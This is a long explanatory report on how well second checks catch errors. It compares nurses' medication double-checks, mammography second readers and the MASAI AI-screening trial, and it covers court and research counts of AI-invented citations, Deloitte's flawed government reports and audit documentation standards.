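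The hospital's policy, which included a flow chart, clearly required the second nurse to verify the order, the dose for the child's weight, the time of the last dose, the calculation and the prepared medicine. Neither nurse was to tell the other what to expect. The observers called a check independent if the nurses did every visible step separately, and primed if one of them gave the other any of the details.

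| | Double-check compulsory | Double-check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Independent check | 36 (1.0%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Primed check | 3,296 (92.5%) | 409 (25.9%) |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 (6.5%) | 1,161 (73.6%) |
| Errors per 100 doses, with a double-check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses, without one | 71 | 37 |
| Odds ratio for an error (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.65–1.21) | 0.71 (0.54–0.95) |

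An error was any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from lateness. One dose could have several errors, so a rate of 72 errors per 100 doses does not mean that 72% of doses had an error.

The odds ratio compares the odds of an error with and without a double-check, and a value below 1 means fewer errors with one. If 40 of every 100 single-checked doses contain an error, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. An odds ratio of 0.89 lowers them to 0.59, which is about 37 doses in 100. The interval from 0.65 to 1.21 corresponds to between 30 and 45 doses in 100. Because that range includes 40, the data don't show that compulsory checks made any difference. They don't rule out a useful benefit either, mainly because only 231 doses went without a full double-check. The result for the potential severity of errors was similar.

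The researchers had only 36 independent checks, too few to analyse separately, so they pooled them with the primed ones. The Sydney result is therefore about primed checks and does not show whether independent ones work.

### When nurses chose to check

Nurses could choose whether to double-check lower-risk medicines such as creams, vitamins and antibiotics taken by mouth. Errors were less likely when they double-checked. In the example above, an odds ratio of 0.71 would mean errors in 32 of 100 doses instead of 40. Most of the difference was in wrong-dose errors.

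Independence can't explain this, because nearly all the voluntary checks were primed too. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help has a specific doubt, and her colleague checks that. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, which fits this explanation.

The other possible explanation is selection. Nurses also double-checked more often when they weren't multitasking, and a nurse who has time to fetch a colleague also has time to measure carefully. The researchers adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, including experience and multitasking, but had no measure of how conscientious each nurse was. Selection could also have hidden part of a real benefit, if nurses asked for help with the doses they were most likely to get wrong. The finding comes from safer medicines, so it doesn't show that hospitals should make checks of dangerous ones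 optional.

An agency that relied on officers to ask for a second opinion would miss errors that raise no doubts, like the one in the summary of Ms Halloran's file.

A double-check in Sydney took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, not counting the time spent finding her. Across the hospital, this added up to about 133 hours of nursing time a day and cost roughly 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

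### How two signatures become a primed check

For *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024), a children's pharmacist observed three children's wards in the north of England for 230 hours and carried out 19 interviews. Policy required an "independent second check" for most medicines, but nurses completed very few. One nurse said that instead, a colleague shows her a bottle and says that it is paracetamol and that the colleague wants 3 ml, and the nurse answers yes or no.

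Sutherland and colleagues trace this habit to the requirement that two registered nurses "sign for" a medicine. To check independently, the second nurse has to leave her own patients, find the prescription, work out the dose from the child's weight and compare it with the syringe. Agreeing without checking takes a few seconds and produces the same signature. Nurses had too little time and too few colleagues to do the full procedure, and some thought it pointless for a medicine and a child they knew well. "It was right on Wednesday, it's still right today," one said of a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts. That is a fair point about the prescription, but a colleague can still draw up the wrong amount.

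The researchers call these checks "performative at best" and suggest that the policy met the organisation's need for control more than any concern of the nurses. A nurse responsible for medication safety at one hospital said her team had asked the children's service whether it wanted to drop the two-nurse rule for oral medicines, and the service had refused at once.

Software did not reliably enforce second checks. One hospital had introduced barcode scanning partly for this purpose, but nurses overrode the system and signed by hand because printers broke down, shared laptops had to be wheeled from room to room, and spilt medicine made labels unreadable. A pharmacy manager said some ward managers liked having the scanning data. In Sydney, nurses were less likely to complete a compulsory double-check with electronic charts than with paper ones, perhaps because both nurses had to log in to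 sign.

A double-check can miss errors even when nurses carry it out. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were already present when the nurses did their double-check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses had discussed the step that was wrong. People may also skip most of the steps. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving strong painkillers, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check items.

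The same problem can arise when people check AI output, because two people can satisfy any form that asks for two names by having one tell the other the answer. If both nurses signed for every completed check in Sydney, an auditor reading the charts would have found 3,332 double-checks on 3,563 doses, a compliance rate of 93.5%, and no sign that only 36 were independent. The logs that the EU will require for biometric matches have the same weakness. The Sydney error rates and the 6.4 minutes don't apply to AI output, because comparing a syringe with a chart is a different task from comparing a summary with a 140-page file.

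### What has improved compliance

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies, ten of them on why nurses do or don't follow the procedure. Interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a free colleague all made proper checks less likely. Junior nurses hesitated to ask senior ones, for fear of annoying them or seeming to question their expertise. In one British children's hospital, nurses completed 11 of the 15 steps at least 90% of the time. The step they skipped most often was the independent check of the dose calculation, which they did only 30% of the time.

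The other four studies tested ways to increase double-checking.

| Programme | How researchers measured checking | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers for the second nurse's signature on insulin charts, with training and posters (United States) | Signatures on charts | 35% | 72% |
| Two-person check of infusion pumps, built into an existing pause before procedures (United States) | Data forms and electronic records | 0% | 90% |
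| Independent checks of high-risk drugs, with barcodes and audits (China) | Inspections and nursing records | – | 100% |
| Feedback, lectures, posters and a written procedure in a newborn unit (Malaysia) | Hidden observers | 79.3% | 4.7% |

The Malaysian figures cover only the second check of the drug calculation. This check almost disappeared after the training, apparently because nurses couldn't find a free colleague or didn't like to interrupt one. The training probably didn't cause the fall, since several other steps improved and the two periods of observation were a year apart. But this was the only programme that researchers evaluated by secretly watching nurses, and its result is a reason to be wary of the results from the others. For instance, researchers evaluated stickers by counting signatures, which the stickers made easier to add.

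The evidence for the pump programme is better. Staff revised it over 24 rounds, and it caught four programming errors before the drugs reached patients, without meaningfully delaying procedures. But Zhao and colleagues don't give the total number of cases, and nobody reported how many errors the checks missed.

### The case for independent checks

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm. Only three of the studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones, and poor results from primed checks don't show that independent checks would fail. None of the studies measured harm to patients.

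The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety organisation, replied a month later, before the Sydney results came out. ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* argues that weak studies of badly performed checks are no reason to abandon well-performed ones. Ten of the 13 studies reviewed were of poor or fair quality. Six measured only compliance, and the other seven, which compared errors, all found fewer with a double-check.

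The best experiment on double-checking randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to double-check or single-check in a simulated case with planted errors. By one count, seven of the 21 double-checking pairs caught the errors, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs. With so few pairs, that gap could be chance, and most pairs in both groups missed the errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) reports that double-checking had a clearer advantage for a simple error, such as a wrong vial, than for an error in a dose calculated from the patient's weight.

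ISMP also recommends reserving independent checks for a few of the most dangerous drugs and tasks, whereas the Sydney policy covered about seven in ten of the doses observed. It advises against requiring the checks for all children, and says hospitals should first consider stronger measures, such as physical barriers and computer alerts that staff can't skip. When hospitals do use a double-check, ISMP says each nurse should consider whether the drug and dose make sense for the patient, as well as confirming that the labels match.

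ISMP is right that nobody has shown independent checks to be useless. But the Sydney hospital had a detailed definition, and its staff double-checked more than nine doses in ten, yet only 36 of the checks were independent. A safeguard is of little practical use if hospitals can't get people to carry it out, however well it might work. Requiring far fewer checks and allowing enough time for them may solve this problem, though Zhao and colleagues say researchers still need to run experiments comparing independent double-checking with single-checking.

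One cancer clinic in Singapore dropped compulsory double-checks after staff had come to treat them as a "ritualistic chant" and an attempt to make them independent had failed. Reported errors fell from between six and eight a year to four. This is weak evidence that fewer errors occurred, because with fewer second checkers there may be fewer people to notice and report them.

### Second readers in breast screening

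Breast screening also uses two people for each decision, but giving the second opinion is a separate task. European guidelines recommend that two trained readers examine every woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). In England, if the readers disagree about recalling her for tests, a third reader or a group decides.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that, in a Dutch region, adding a second reader who did not know the first reader's decision raised the number of cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screens. The second reader also raised the share of women recalled from 3.0% to 3.6%, and most recalled women do not have cancer.

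In breast cancer screening, second readers who can see the first reader's decision are influenced by it, but only moderately. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the records of 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader saw no need for a recall, hiding the decision made no difference. Hiding it also had no clear effect on the number of cancers found. However, most centres always used the same method, so other differences between centres may have affected the comparison.

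Blinding seemed to matter more in the south of the Netherlands, where a screening programme alternated monthly between blinded and unblinded reading for two years. Blinded pairs found 83% of cancers and unblinded pairs 76%. But this programme recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed, so each extra disagreement led to tests, and blinded reading also led to more false alarms.

Seniority matters too, as it does among nurses. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found that second readers in north-east Scotland agreed more often with more experienced colleagues. The researchers detected no effect on the number of cancers found, but they could not tell which readers had looked at their colleague's opinion.

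### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could help decide which mammograms needed a second reader. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by Transpara, an AI system that looks for signs of cancer in mammograms. The system gave each set of images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading.

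*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

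| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

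AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and false alarms were about as common in both groups. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The ratio of the interval cancer rate in the AI group to that in the other group was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial ruled out a 20% increase but did not establish a decrease. Some of the extra cancers found might never have harmed the women. The AI group had 23 more in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, although about half of these were high-grade.

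*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues on the first 80,000 women, shows how the trial saved so much work. Only 7% of the women in the AI group had a score of 10, but they had 208 of the 244 cancers found. The second radiologist therefore read images from a group with roughly one cancer in every 14 women, compared with one in 1,000 among the rest. An office could likewise send a second officer only the claims most likely to be wrong, if it had a reliable way to identify them.

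In both groups of MASAI, the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, so the trial did not test independent checking. The papers' term "single-blinded" refers to the women and the staff who took the images. Radiologists in the AI group also saw the risk score from the start. Lång and colleagues intended this, expecting a low score to make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women and a high score to make them less likely to miss cancers. They saw no sign of harmful automation bias, but warn that radiologists could come to rely on the AI too much over time.

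Other researchers kept the AI's opinion separate from the radiologists'. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which two radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set threshold, the case went to a meeting for discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This design is closer to an independent check, and it did better than conventional reading.

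MASAI is a limited guide to other uses of AI. All the readings were done at one Swedish unit, mostly by very experienced radiologists, and the trial changed several things at once, so the separate effects of the scores, the marks and the choice of readers are unknown. The software also does one narrow task with a measurable error rate, whereas a language model's summary of a benefits file contains dozens of claims of different kinds, usually with no tested score for how likely each is to be wrong.

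### Why a second reading beats a second signature

The work itself is a likely reason that second opinions work better in screening than on the wards. Blinding can't be the main reason, because the second readers in MASAI were not blinded. A second radiologist opens the images, which are the primary source, in time the clinic has set aside for reading them. Readers in England must examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year. A second nurse gives her opinion in the middle of other work, often after hearing the answer. Screening programmes also have a procedure for disagreement, so a reader who objects doesn't have to win an argument with a senior colleague at a patient's bedside.

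Screening programmes also find out whether their readers were right, because biopsies confirm or rule out cancer in the women who are recalled, and cancer registries later reveal many of the cancers that readers missed. By contrast, a nurse who approves a slightly wrong dose usually hears nothing more about it. In Sydney, counting the errors took seven observers and a reviewer.

Feedback on checks is more useful when hospitals record each checker's result separately. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* describes a Dutch plan to record the first and second readers' scores separately and automatically, and to monitor each radiologist's performance. With two separate scores and a later diagnosis, a programme can calculate how often each reader misses a cancer that the other finds. It couldn't calculate this from two signatures on a medicine chart, which record only that both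 nurses agreed.

A benefits agency has no equivalent of a cancer registry, but it could create its own feedback by having experienced officers decide a random sample of closed cases again from the original documents, without seeing the AI summary or the first decision.

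## Counts of errors that passed review in courts, research and consulting

Almost anyone can look up a reference in a court filing, a scientific paper or a consultant's published report. If a lawyer cites a decision that doesn't exist, the opposing lawyer or the judge may look for it, whereas an officer's misreading of a benefits file usually stays in the file. Errors that outsiders find in filings, papers and reports have already got past the people who were supposed to check them, so counting these errors gives some idea of how checking fails in ordinary work.

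### A lawyer's duty to check

American lawyers were responsible for their citations long before chatbots existed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it.

In 2024 the American Bar Association, the main national organisation for lawyers, applied this duty to AI in its Formal Opinion 512. Lawyers must review AI output before submitting it to a court, including checking citations and correcting errors of fact and law (Robinson, Dickens and Gershenfeld, *Verify, Guide, Train*, 2026).

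The English High Court reached the same position in June 2025 in *Ayinde*, a ruling on two cases. In one, a barrister had cited five decisions that did not exist. In the other, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had researched them with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on that research. The judges said that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. They added that guidance alone was not enough, and that the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers had to take practical measures.

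The barrister denied using AI, but the judges found that she had not coherently explained where the five cases came from. They concluded that she had either deliberately included fake citations or used AI and lied about it. If she had tried to record where she read each decision, she would have discovered before filing that the cases did not exist.

*AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post quoting the Guardian, describes a senior crown prosecutor who has cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court since the ruling. The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

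### Certification orders in Florida

Some American courts now want a more explicit promise that filings have been checked. In January 2026 the chief judge of Florida's Eleventh Judicial Circuit, which covers Miami-Dade County, issued order 26-04, *Disclosure of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026). Anyone who used generative AI to prepare a filing had to say so on the face of the filing and certify that its facts, authorities and citations "have been independently reviewed and verified for accuracy". If someone broke the order, a judge could strike out the filing, fine them, begin contempt proceedings or refer a lawyer to the Florida Bar.

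The certificate didn't have to name the person who did the checking or the sources they opened, so its wording would be the same whether the lawyer had read every decision or none.

In May the chief judge replaced it with order 26-15, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026). This required signers to certify that they had personally read and verified every citation and had checked any language the AI drafted, including quotations. It exempted people who used AI only for routine legal research, checking citations or correcting grammar. The order itself contains wrong cross-references that survived review. It requires filers to disclose AI use as set out in paragraph 8, but the certificate is in paragraph 7, which refers to itself where it should evidently refer to paragraph 6.

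Nine days later, the Supreme Court of Florida barred all such local requirements, effective 15 June. The court called the local orders reasonable in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), but said they had created a patchwork of different obligations. It changed the statewide rule on signatures instead.

| Rule | Filings covered | What the signer states |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 11 | All | Legal arguments have a proper basis, after reasonable inquiry |
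| Order 26-04 (January to May 2026) | Those prepared with generative AI | Facts, authorities and citations independently reviewed and verified |
| Order 26-15 (May to June 2026) | Those containing material generated by AI | Every citation read and verified; AI's quotations, facts and analysis checked |
| Florida rule 2.515 (from 15 June 2026) | All | Authorities "exist and are accurately cited" |

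The statewide rule covers people who don't realise they have used AI, which may happen when a search engine puts an AI answer above its results. But it no longer requires signers to state that they have read the decisions they cite. It also leaves some doubt about whether a lawyer who cites a real case for a point it does not support has "accurately cited" it.

The tallies of court cases don't show whether any of these promises reduces errors. The largest database lists the court and date of each case, but not whether the court required a certificate. Florida could provide a good test, because several of its circuits adopted such orders and all had to stop enforcing them on the same day. A researcher could check every citation in a random sample of filings from circuits with and without orders, before, during and after the orders were in force. Comparing the number of sanctions would be much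 less informative, because a judge who has just issued an order is probably more alert to violations.

Other courts could also be compared. Crowell & Moring's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In as Fake Citations Persist* describes a federal judge in Pennsylvania who required disclosure and a certificate, and a chief judge in Texas who only reminded people of their existing duties.

### Filings that had already passed a check

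People sometimes sign certificates without doing the work. One court's standing order required a lawyer or a lawyer's paralegal to check every citation and whether it supported the point. A lawyer certified that he had complied, "which was not true", the judge wrote in an order quoted in *Lawyers' Bar Journal Article Discussing Their AI Hallucination Errors*. The certificate helped the judge hold him responsible, but it didn't prevent the brief from being filed.

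Other lawyers check their briefs but miss the errors. In August 2026 a federal court in North Carolina dealt with a brief containing fabricated quotations. The lawyer said she ran her briefs through a LexisNexis analysis tool and fixed any error that looked "alarming", according to EDRM's *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient* (2026). Either the tool missed the quotations or she didn't recognise its warnings as serious. She also failed to file the court's AI certificate, which she said was inadvertent.

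AI errors have also passed review at large firms with formal procedures. Sullivan & Cromwell, a well-known American law firm, apologised to a bankruptcy judge in April 2026 for a filing that contained such errors. The firm said that its staff had not followed its AI policy and that a separate citation review had also missed the mistakes. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that the firm's opponents found them.

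Daily Journal's *Alabama case shows how AI shortcuts can be a fast track* describes two motions that led to sanctions after three lawyers had handled them. One lawyer drafted the motions and sent them to a partner, who added cases from ChatGPT without checking them. The first lawyer then signed the revised motions without checking the new citations. The partner in charge later reviewed one of the motions and didn't check its new citations either.

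Lawyers have left AI errors in briefs even after being told there were problems. In a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, the defendants told the court that a brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. The next day the lawyer responsible admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a correction. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), he had removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. Robinson and colleagues describe a similar failure in *Lacey v. State Farm*, in which lawyers replaced a faulty brief after the court raised concerns but left about half a dozen AI errors in the new one.

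These cases show that a completed review can miss errors, but not how often reviews succeed. For example, a judge never hears about an invented case that a firm's citation check catches before filing.

### How many court cases there are

The largest tally is an online database that Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started in 2025. It covers court decisions worldwide that found or implied that someone had relied on invented material from AI. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). In October, Vaquill AI (2026), a legal software company, counted 2,184 cases, of which 1,492, or about two thirds, were from the United States.

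A group at Princeton University reports more than 1,000 filings. Liu and colleagues combined their own search with other trackers, so their figure partly overlaps with those trackers' counts. Many articles also quote Charlotin's total at different dates, so 1,600 cases on one website and 2,184 on another may be earlier and later versions of the same count.

The number of new cases in Charlotin's database seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin mostly attributes this to better AI models, and does not think there are many cases, all things considered.

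Part of the latest drop is probably due to a delay in recording cases. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the fourth-quarter count, so some of the additions must have been older decisions. The totals for recent quarters will probably rise as Charlotin finds more. Still, the count fell 19% from the first quarter to the third, and better models are a plausible reason for some of that decline.

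A large gap between cheap and expensive models would complicate that explanation. Liu and colleagues gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The newest model, GPT-5.1, invented 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than an earlier model. GPT-5.1 is now about a year old, and the Thai study found that the best current models make far fewer such mistakes. The number of court cases therefore depends partly on which models people without much money use.

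The tallies are also a poor guide to who makes the most mistakes. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) classified 64% of his entries under people and companies without a lawyer and 18% under lawyers. The rest were mixed or unclear. Lee, a barrister, warns that his collection includes suspected and disputed cases, and that its percentages are not error rates. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, found that 114 cases involving lawyers came overwhelmingly from solo practices and small firms. These firms have fewer colleagues available to check a brief, but there are also very many such firms.

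To turn a count into an error rate, we need to know how many filings could have contained the error. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divided more than 955 known American cases by roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023, and got about one in 41,000. But many lawsuits never involve an AI-drafted argument, and including them makes the rate misleadingly low. The rate should be based on filings in which AI supplied legal citations, but nobody knows how many of those exist. Clio, which sells software to law firms, also points out that the figure covers only errors that someone caught.

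### From invented cases to false quotations

As models improve and lawyers learn to look up case names, the remaining errors become harder to spot. In February 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit observed in *Fletcher v. Experian* that the problem now often takes the form of "false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases" (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A November 2025 entry in Charlotin's database fits this pattern, with one invented case and four misrepresented ones in a British immigration matter.

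A government brief in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) contained false quotations from court decisions and regulations. According to FindLaw, the plaintiff, a retired military lawyer representing himself, noticed that the brief did not read like the sources it cited. Few people suing the government without a lawyer would have known those sources well enough to notice. The court held the government's lawyer responsible for his citations, regardless of how they got into the brief.

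Liu and colleagues measured how well software can find the different kinds of error. They took excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers commonly used AI, and planted false citations in them. GPT-5, which could search legal databases and the web, caught 82.8% of the errors overall.

| Planted error | Caught by GPT-5 with search |
|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% |
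| Case name does not match the reference | 97.1% |
| Real case does not support the point | 84.0% |
| Quotation is not in the case | 82.6% |
| Page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The model did badly on page numbers because free databases often leave out the official page breaks, and a better model would have the same problem. The software found more than ten genuine typing errors that the original lawyers had missed, so it could be useful as a first check. But a lawyer who relied on it alone would have filed about one in six of the misrepresented cases.

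The number of court cases may also be falling because errors have become subtler. If judges and opponents miss false quotations more often than invented cases, known failures could fall while actual failures stayed the same. Measuring how much of the decline this explains would require checking a random sample of filings.

### Invalid references in research papers

Counts from research papers come closer to a true error rate, because researchers can check every reference in a large collection instead of waiting for complaints. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu and colleagues examined 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at eight major conferences on AI and computer security. Their software searched for each title in academic databases and then on the web. It flagged 2,530 citations, which 16 people checked by hand over about a month.

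The team found invalid citations in 604 papers, or 1.07%. They could not trace 603 of the cited works, and another 135 citations had incorrect details. The share of papers with at least one invalid citation averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose by about 81%, to 1.61%, in 2025.

AI tools probably contributed to the increase, but the study can't prove it. People were already citing papers incorrectly at a fairly steady rate before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If the older kinds of mistake continued at that rate, they would account for more than half of the affected papers in 2025.

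Some errors also spread by copying. Sixteen papers cited the AugMix paper under the same incorrect title. Xu and colleagues traced the mistake to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website where conferences publish and review papers. An author who confirmed the title by finding it in another paper would have relied on the same faulty button.

The true rate of citation errors is certainly higher than 1.07%, because the software compared only titles. A citation passed if its title closely matched that of a real work, even if the work had nothing to do with the claim.

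The larger study by Zhao and colleagues covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, including biomedical and social science papers. They estimate about 147,000 invented references in 2025, which suggests that the problem extends well beyond computer science. Invented references were especially common in papers by small teams and early-career authors. Journals and the websites that screen early drafts caught only a fraction of them.

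### Why reviewers leave references alone

Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers and received 94 usable responses. Of the respondents, 41.5% said they copied ready-made reference entries into their papers without checking them. Among the 75 who used AI for research, 17.3% had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Of the 30 who had worked as peer reviewers, 76.7% did not check references thoroughly and 80% had never suspected a fake one.

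The reviewer figures come from only 30 people, and people who volunteer for a survey about false citations may not be typical. Respondents probably also overstated how careful they were. The share who reported verifying references (86.7%) is hard to reconcile with the number who copied them unchecked.

Reviewers who don't check references have an understandable reason, since few papers contain an invalid one. At the 2025 rate, a reviewer of ten papers would have about a 15% chance of receiving at least one with an invalid citation. The papers in the study had about 39 references each, so a reviewer would have to check roughly 2,400 references on average to find one affected paper. Submitted papers may contain more errors than published ones, but software is still better suited to this work, and 70.2% of respondents strongly supported automatic checks at submission.

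Software helps less with deciding whether a real source supports a claim. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed 203 from AI and human-computer interaction research. The interviewed reviewers considered citations important but gave checking them a low priority. They checked only some citations and differed in which ones they chose.

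Reviewers had little guidance on checking references. Fang and colleagues read the 2026 reviewer guidelines of six leading conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest in AI. Most asked reviewers to consider how a paper fits into earlier research. Only ICLR told them to look up related work and citations, and none explained how to judge whether a source supports a claim. A completed peer review therefore means that experts assessed the paper, but it is almost no evidence that anyone opened its references.

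Checking citations has also become more work. Papers at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, cited about 15 works on average in the 1980s and more than 80 in 2024. In GHOSTCITE's survey, 91.5% of respondents said that authors were mainly responsible for accurate citations. That is sensible, but it also gives reviewers and publishers a reason to leave the checking to someone else.

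### Deloitte's reports for two governments

Consulting firms usually review their reports internally before the client reviews them. In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte, for which it had agreed to pay about A$440,000. The report examined the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations, so mistakes in this area could affect people's incomes.

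Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a law professor with a book Rudge had never heard of. The book did not exist, and he found other invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. He caught the first error because he knew the field, and a reader from another field might have missed it.

Deloitte issued a corrected report in October 2025 that disclosed its use of OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The firm also agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee, but maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations.

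Rudge disagreed, pointing out that in some places the corrected report had replaced one invented reference with several real ones. To him, this suggested that the original claims were not based on any particular evidence. A source found after a claim was written may be real and support the claim, but it can't be where the claim came from.

Many of Deloitte's findings may still be right. The firm examined the department's own rules and software, and a false reference to a law book doesn't make those observations wrong. An invented citation also doesn't prove that the statement it's attached to is false. But outsiders couldn't tell which findings were based on direct examination, which on real publications, and which on plausible text alone. With verification records made at the time, the department could have tested the firm's reply instead of having to trust it.

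A second case came to light in Canada in November 2025. Newfoundland and Labrador had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a long-term plan for its health workforce, which the province released that May. The Independent, a local news site, reported that the plan contained at least four citations to research papers that did not exist. Some credited real researchers with work they had never done.

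Deloitte Canada said it stood by its recommendations and would correct the citations. It said AI had not written the report but had helped with a small number of research citations. Like the Australian defence, this one separates the references from the reasoning. It is plausible if the consultants reached their conclusions first and used AI only to fill in the footnotes, but in that case those footnotes were not evidence for the conclusions.

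The province's reporters had a reason to look closely at the health plan, because two months earlier journalists had found false citations in the province's school plan, which had different authors. The health plan had been public for about six months before anyone reported its errors.

### Errors that nobody looks for

Counts like these grow when more people check for errors. According to an ABA Journal report quoted by Currier (2026), American judges have begun criticising lawyers who fail to spot fake citations in their opponents' filings, and in at least two cases they refused to award fees or grant relief to such lawyers. This gives lawyers a strong reason to check their opponents' citations, which could raise the number of known cases even if filings became more accurate.

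Companies that sell detection software also have a reason to search for errors and publicise them. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, June 2026) reported numerous AI hallucinations in a report by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. It also included a warning from GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, that false citations were increasing. The errors can be real even if a company profits from publicising them, but a run of such discoveries doesn't establish that consultants make more mistakes than before.

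Investigators may also blame AI for errors that people made. In March 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each over more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations. LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that the court did not expressly find that AI had produced them. The court said lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file, wherever it came from.

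Misuse of a source can go unnoticed for decades. Fang and colleagues describe a short 1980 letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients given narcotics. Authors have since cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients. Because the letter exists, an automatic check of its title would have passed all of those citations.

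The false sentence about Ms Halloran's walking is the same kind of error, but it is in a private file, where no opposing lawyer, professor or journalist will come across it. Ms Halloran may not know which sentence cost her the allowance. To count such errors, her agency would have to recheck closed cases itself, including those nobody had complained about.

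## What inspections of financial audit files reveal about records

Regulators of financial auditors already recheck closed files in this way and publish how many fell short. An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. The papers behind that opinion, called working papers or the audit file, are verification records on a large scale.

### What the file has to contain

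Many countries use International Standard on Auditing 230 (ISA 230) or a local version of it. The central test in Hong Kong's version, HKICPA's *HKSA 230 Audit Documentation*, is whether an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit can understand from the file what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded on significant matters. That auditor may come from inside or outside the firm, according to the British version from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees the auditors of Britain's listed companies, banks and insurers.

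The American standard, *AS 1215*, applies the same test. It comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Under the standard, the file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. It must include information that contradicts the auditor's conclusion on a significant issue, and a team member who disagrees with the conclusion should document that too. If the finished file doesn't show that the team carried out a procedure, the auditor needs other persuasive evidence that it did, and a spoken explanation is not enough on its own.

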